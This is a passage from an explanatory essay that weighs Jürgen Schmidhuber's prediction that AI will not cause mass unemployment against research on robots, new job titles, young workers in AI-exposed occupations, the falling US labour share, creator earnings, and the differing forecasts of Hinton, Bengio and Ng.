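Several differences between the two countries probably explain the contrast. German unions and works councils, which represent employees inside a company, often accept modest pay in return for job security, and dismissing people is harder in Germany than in the United States. German firms also traditionally train their own staff. Strong exports gave German manufacturers more customers when robots cut their costs, and the country makes many robots itself. The studies do not measure how much each difference contributed, so another country might not get the German result by changing its labour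 laws.

Newer studies follow individual firms and show why a company's own experience with robots can mislead. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) found that French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015 later employed more people, but their competitors employed fewer, and total employment in the affected industries fell. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Hans Koster and Ceren Ozgen (2023) similarly found that Dutch workers who did routine or replaceable tasks had lower earnings and employment, while their colleagues gained.

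Evidence from Japan, the country with the longest experience of industrial robots, suggests the opposite. *Robots and Employment*, by Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito (2024), examines the effects of falling prices for particular kinds of robots between 1978 and 2017. Cheaper welding robots, for instance, benefited carmakers more than electronics firms. The industries and areas that gained most from falling prices installed more robots and employed more people.

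In *Will Robots Replace Workers?* (2024), Dario Guarascio, Alessandro Piccirillo and Jelena Reljic pooled 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies. After correcting for a tendency to publish negative estimates, they found an average effect close to zero. This supports Schmidhuber's claim that industrial robots did not cause mass joblessness, and is better evidence than the four countries he cites. But these robots did a narrow range of tasks, mostly in factories, so the studies cannot show what would happen if machines did almost all of the hard work, as he expects.

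### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

Schmidhuber's other historical claim is that nobody can foresee the new jobs. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and colleagues investigated where such jobs come from. They searched the lists of job titles that the US Census Bureau uses to classify people's answers, looking for titles that first appeared in each decade between 1940 and 2018. The new titles include mental-health counsellor, hypnotherapist, conference planner and sommelier, all of which would fit among Schmidhuber's luxury jobs.

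"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs in specialities that did not exist in 1940. The figure is an estimate because the census counts workers by broad occupation, not by individual title. A new title can also describe partly old work, so 60% is not the share of people who would otherwise be jobless. Even so, the finding strongly supports the idea that people keep finding new things to pay each other for.

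To examine technology's role, the team compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers do, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces. Augmentation led to new job titles and more demand for workers, while automation reduced demand. New titles also appeared where demand for an occupation's services grew, for example because the population had aged. So the exact jobs may be hard to predict, but the areas in which they will appear are more predictable than Schmidhuber suggests.

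From 1940 to 1980, much new work was in factory and office jobs with middling pay. Since 1980, it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in badly paid services. A factory worker without a degree who loses a job today has fewer new jobs at similar pay to move into.

The creation of new work may also be falling behind automation. Autor and his colleagues found that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly over the past four decades than in the four before, while the boost from augmentation has not grown. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) found a similar pattern in *Automation and New Tasks*, using changes in the labour share of American industries. Between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced demand for labour by about 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%, so the two almost cancelled out. Between 1987 and 2017, the loss grew to 0.70% a year and the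 gain shrank to 0.35%, so new tasks offset only half of the loss.

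## What the record of AI at work shows so far

Most of those studies end before companies used AI for office work on a large scale. Schmidhuber's pattern, in which machines take some jobs, people find others and unemployment stays low, has so far held for the United States as a whole since ChatGPT appeared. It looks weaker for people in their early twenties, and workers' share of income has fallen despite low unemployment.

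### The American job market in late 2026

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, compared with about 3.6% when OpenAI released ChatGPT four years earlier. Rainey (2026) writes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell by 0.1 points that month for the wrong reason. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 people in November and by 1 million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, while analysts had expected them to add 90,000.

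One of the economists Rainey quotes called the report "awesomely strong", because most people who want to work already have jobs. That may be right, and AI need not be the reason the labour force is shrinking, since retirement and lower immigration also shrink it. But the unemployment rate can stay low when the labour force shrinks, a weakness that South Korea's figures also show.

AI has also not reached most US workplaces. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of US business establishments use it, with the share above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Such limited adoption makes a low unemployment rate less reassuring about AI's effect on jobs.

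Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. Lichtenberg points out that the count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that companies never advertise. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway but blamed on AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which keeps a separate count, recorded a record 38,579 job cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October.

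Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026), published in April, also estimates AI's net effect on employment, including the jobs it supports. It puts the loss at roughly 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year and the rise in the unemployment rate at 0.1 percentage points. Over twelve months that is about 190,000 jobs, or a little over 0.1% of the national total. The loss is small nationally, but workers whom AI displaces take about five weeks longer to find a job, and those aged 35 and over do worst, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

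### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 through June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then split them into five groups. Software development and customer service are among the occupations more exposed to AI.

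They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups ended 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three. That gap was 15% a year earlier, and there was no comparable gap among older workers.

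Employers created this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, without firing more of them. German manufacturers did much the same when they installed robots. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves.

Part of this fits Schmidhuber's pattern well. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9%, because growth in the less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss. But the headcounts do not show whether someone who failed to get a programming job found other work that pays as well.

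Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid claiming that AI caused the gap. Among firms with records back to 2018, young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The difference shrank to 9 points when they adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree, and to 8 points when they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work. The last estimate was uncertain enough that the true figure could be zero. The degree adjustment is hard to interpret because graduates may be having a bad few years for other reasons, or AI may be hurting their prospects because it is good at what universities teach. Some of the divergence also began around the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released.

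The data are also a limited test of Schmidhuber's prediction that people will invent new jobs, because many would do so by starting a business or working for themselves. The self-employed are not on anyone's payroll, and the main sample leaves out firms founded after January 2021. The team found similar results when it let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP's clients may not represent new businesses well.

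Other American studies have had mixed results. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, using data up to 2024, found that employment grew more in sectors with greater exposure to AI. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), found from CVs and job advertisements that companies that advertised for people to build AI into their operations later hired fewer junior staff than other companies.

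In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) observed AI use more directly. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 exposed occupations including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. On average, using a chatbot had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, even for people who used one every day, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%.

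Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark, as in the United States, but just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbot use as at those that did. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the American gap, and it conflicts with Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's result. Humlum and Vestergaard question whether job advertisements are a good guide to which firms use AI.

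The Danish study also has a limitation, because a comparison between firms will miss a drop in hiring that AI causes at every firm in an occupation, for example because clients now write their own marketing copy. Its records stop in December 2024. AI has become far more capable since then and the American gap has widened, so the Danish result describes an early stage.

The survey offers some support for the idea that technology creates work. About 8% of chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote AI said it had given them entirely new tasks, compared with about 17% of those whose employers promoted it. These tasks included checking AI output and writing rules for its use. They are additions to existing office jobs, though, and have little to do with play or meeting people.

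### Full employment with a smaller share of income

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income earned in the economy. They are on course to fall below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

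Workers' share of a company's income can fall without anyone losing a job. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year after paying its suppliers, and employs 100 people at $50,000 each, so workers get 50%. The next year it earns $11 million and gives everyone a 4% rise. The wage bill is now $5.2 million and the workers' share is 47.3%, although all 100 people are still employed and better paid.

In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein, who writes as econjared, explains that the labour share changes by roughly the growth in pay, minus inflation, minus the growth in productivity. In the third quarter, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% while labour cost per unit of output fell by 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Hourly pay therefore grew by only about 2.9%. The average worker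 kept a job but could buy slightly less with the pay, because wages rose by 3% in the year to November while inflation was 3.7%.

AI cannot account for all of this. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, reports that on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' different measure, workers' share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Most of that decline came before ChatGPT. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculated that the share had fallen 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level, and that its path resembled earlier recoveries (*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, Liberty Street Economics, 2026). They list older technology, the growth of dominant "superstar" firms and higher profit margins among the explanations researchers have proposed for the long decline.

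Some of the decline is also an accounting effect. econjared cites work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since 2000 to tax changes. The changes encouraged business owners, such as doctors and consultants, to report their pay as profits instead of salaries.

AI may still be adding to the trend, since it can raise profits at chipmakers and software firms without replacing any employees. Schmidhuber's forecast that "the little guy" will capture most of the value from AI was about the long run, so a few bad years do not refute it. But income has been moving away from the little guy, and the unemployment rate he relies on does not measure this shift.

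### Video bloggers and other new jobs

Online content creation, Schmidhuber's favourite example of unforeseen work, has become a substantial occupation. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group for online advertising, estimated in *Measuring the Digital Economy* (2025) that online creators in the United States did the equivalent of 1.5 million full-time jobs in 2024, up from 200,000 in 2020. The 2024 figure is a little under 1% of American employment. Ten people who each spend four hours a week on their channels count as one full-time job, so the estimate doesn't show how many people make a living from creating.

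Few online creators earn a good living. Goldman Sachs estimated in *The creator economy could approach half-a-trillion dollars by 2027* (2023) that there were 50 million creators worldwide and that about 4% of them made more than $100,000 a year. Attention is even more concentrated. In *YouTube channels, uploads and views* (2018), Mathias Bärtl found that 3% of channels received 85% of all views. If 1,000 channels split a million views this way, the top 30 would average about 28,000 each and the other 970 about 155. At these ratios, a laid-off office worker who starts a channel would probably earn almost nothing.

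AI-generated music and video now compete for the same audience. The music streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving 50,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, about a third of all new uploads. These songs attracted only about 0.5% of plays, and Deezer considered most of those plays fraudulent. AI video seems to have found more viewers. When the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account in 2025, about a fifth of the first 500 short videos YouTube showed it were AI-generated.

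Neither figure measures how much income human creators have lost. People also run many of the AI channels and earn money from them, which arguably fits the idea of Homo ludens. The evidence on freelancers is firmer. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, studied the online marketplace Upwork. It found that within months of ChatGPT's release, freelancers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing and editing, were getting 2% fewer jobs and earning 5.2% less a month.

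The largest group of new jobs that economists have linked to AI is in construction, a much more traditional kind of work. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman estimate that construction employment connected with data centres has grown by 319,000 more than the normal trend since 2022. In November 2026, when total employment fell, contractors in trades such as electrical work on non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs. These gains bear out Schmidhuber's 2024 advice about manual skills. But many of these jobs will end when the buildings are finished, and the work is neither playful nor mainly about dealing with people.

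CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* reports that some Americans now earn money by teaching AI the skills they acquired over a career. Few people would have predicted that job in 2017, so it supports Schmidhuber's point about unforeseeable work. But the better these people do the job, the less their old profession may need them.

### What other AI researchers expect

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks massive unemployment is likely. He expects some new jobs, but far fewer than AI eliminates. His main reason is that companies are spending roughly a trillion dollars on data centres and chips and, as he told the US senator Bernie Sanders in November 2025, can recover much of it only by selling AI that does people's work more cheaply. Fore (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*,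 also reports his caveat that ten years out, "we have no idea what's going to happen." Schmidhuber wrote almost the same words about 2035.

Hinton's argument shows what investors hope for, and investors can be wrong. AI companies could also earn the sums involved without causing mass unemployment. If they had to earn $1 trillion a year entirely by replacing workers, and charged employers half of what those workers cost, employers would have to cut $2 trillion in pay and benefits. American pay and benefits total about $16 trillion a year, so the cut would be about an eighth of that if every lost job were American, and much less if the losses were spread around the world.

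Yoshua Bengio bases his forecast on what AI will be able to do. He expects it to take over keyboard jobs first and physical jobs later, unless research hits a scientific obstacle. Royle (2025) reports in *The scientist that helped create AI* that Bengio acknowledges companies need years to fit AI into their work, but thinks they are eager to do it. Schmidhuber agrees with nearly all of this, but the two differ over whether people will keep paying each other once machines can do the work.

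Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now runs an AI education company, expects no mass unemployment. In a May 2026 letter, included in Machine Learning Times' *There will be no AI jobpocalypse* (2026), he argues that AI tools have affected software engineering more than any other field, yet companies are still hiring plenty of software engineers. He adds that AI labs have an incentive to exaggerate how many employees AI can replace, because this makes their technology seem more valuable. That is a fair reason to distrust the labs' forecasts, but it does not apply well to Hinton, who left Google in 2023. Hiring can also be strong overall even if there are fewer openings for beginners, as the payroll data suggest.

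All four forecasts are compatible with 4.0% unemployment in 2026, so another year of low unemployment would do little to show which are right. A recession would be more informative. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Unemployment rises in any recession, so the recovery would be the better test. Hinton and Bengio will look right if employers replace the lost office jobs with software and the people who held them are still out of work years later, while Schmidhuber and Ng will look right if those people find other work, as happened after earlier recessions.

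The share of 25- to 54-year-olds with jobs would be a better measure than the unemployment rate, and retirement hardly affects it. It would also help to follow the people who were 22 when the hiring gap opened. Schmidhuber's view implies that most of them will have found decently paid work by their thirties, possibly in occupations that the census does not list yet. If the gap instead persists as they age, their losses will extend beyond a first job.

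Schmidhuber and Ng could also both be right, for different reasons. If employment holds up because people still have to direct and check AI, that would support Ng. Jobs that survive because customers want a person, even after machines can do the work better, would support Schmidhuber's theory. The clearest sign of this would be growing employment and steady pay in work such as teaching, coaching and live performance, even though customers know a cheaper AI version is available.
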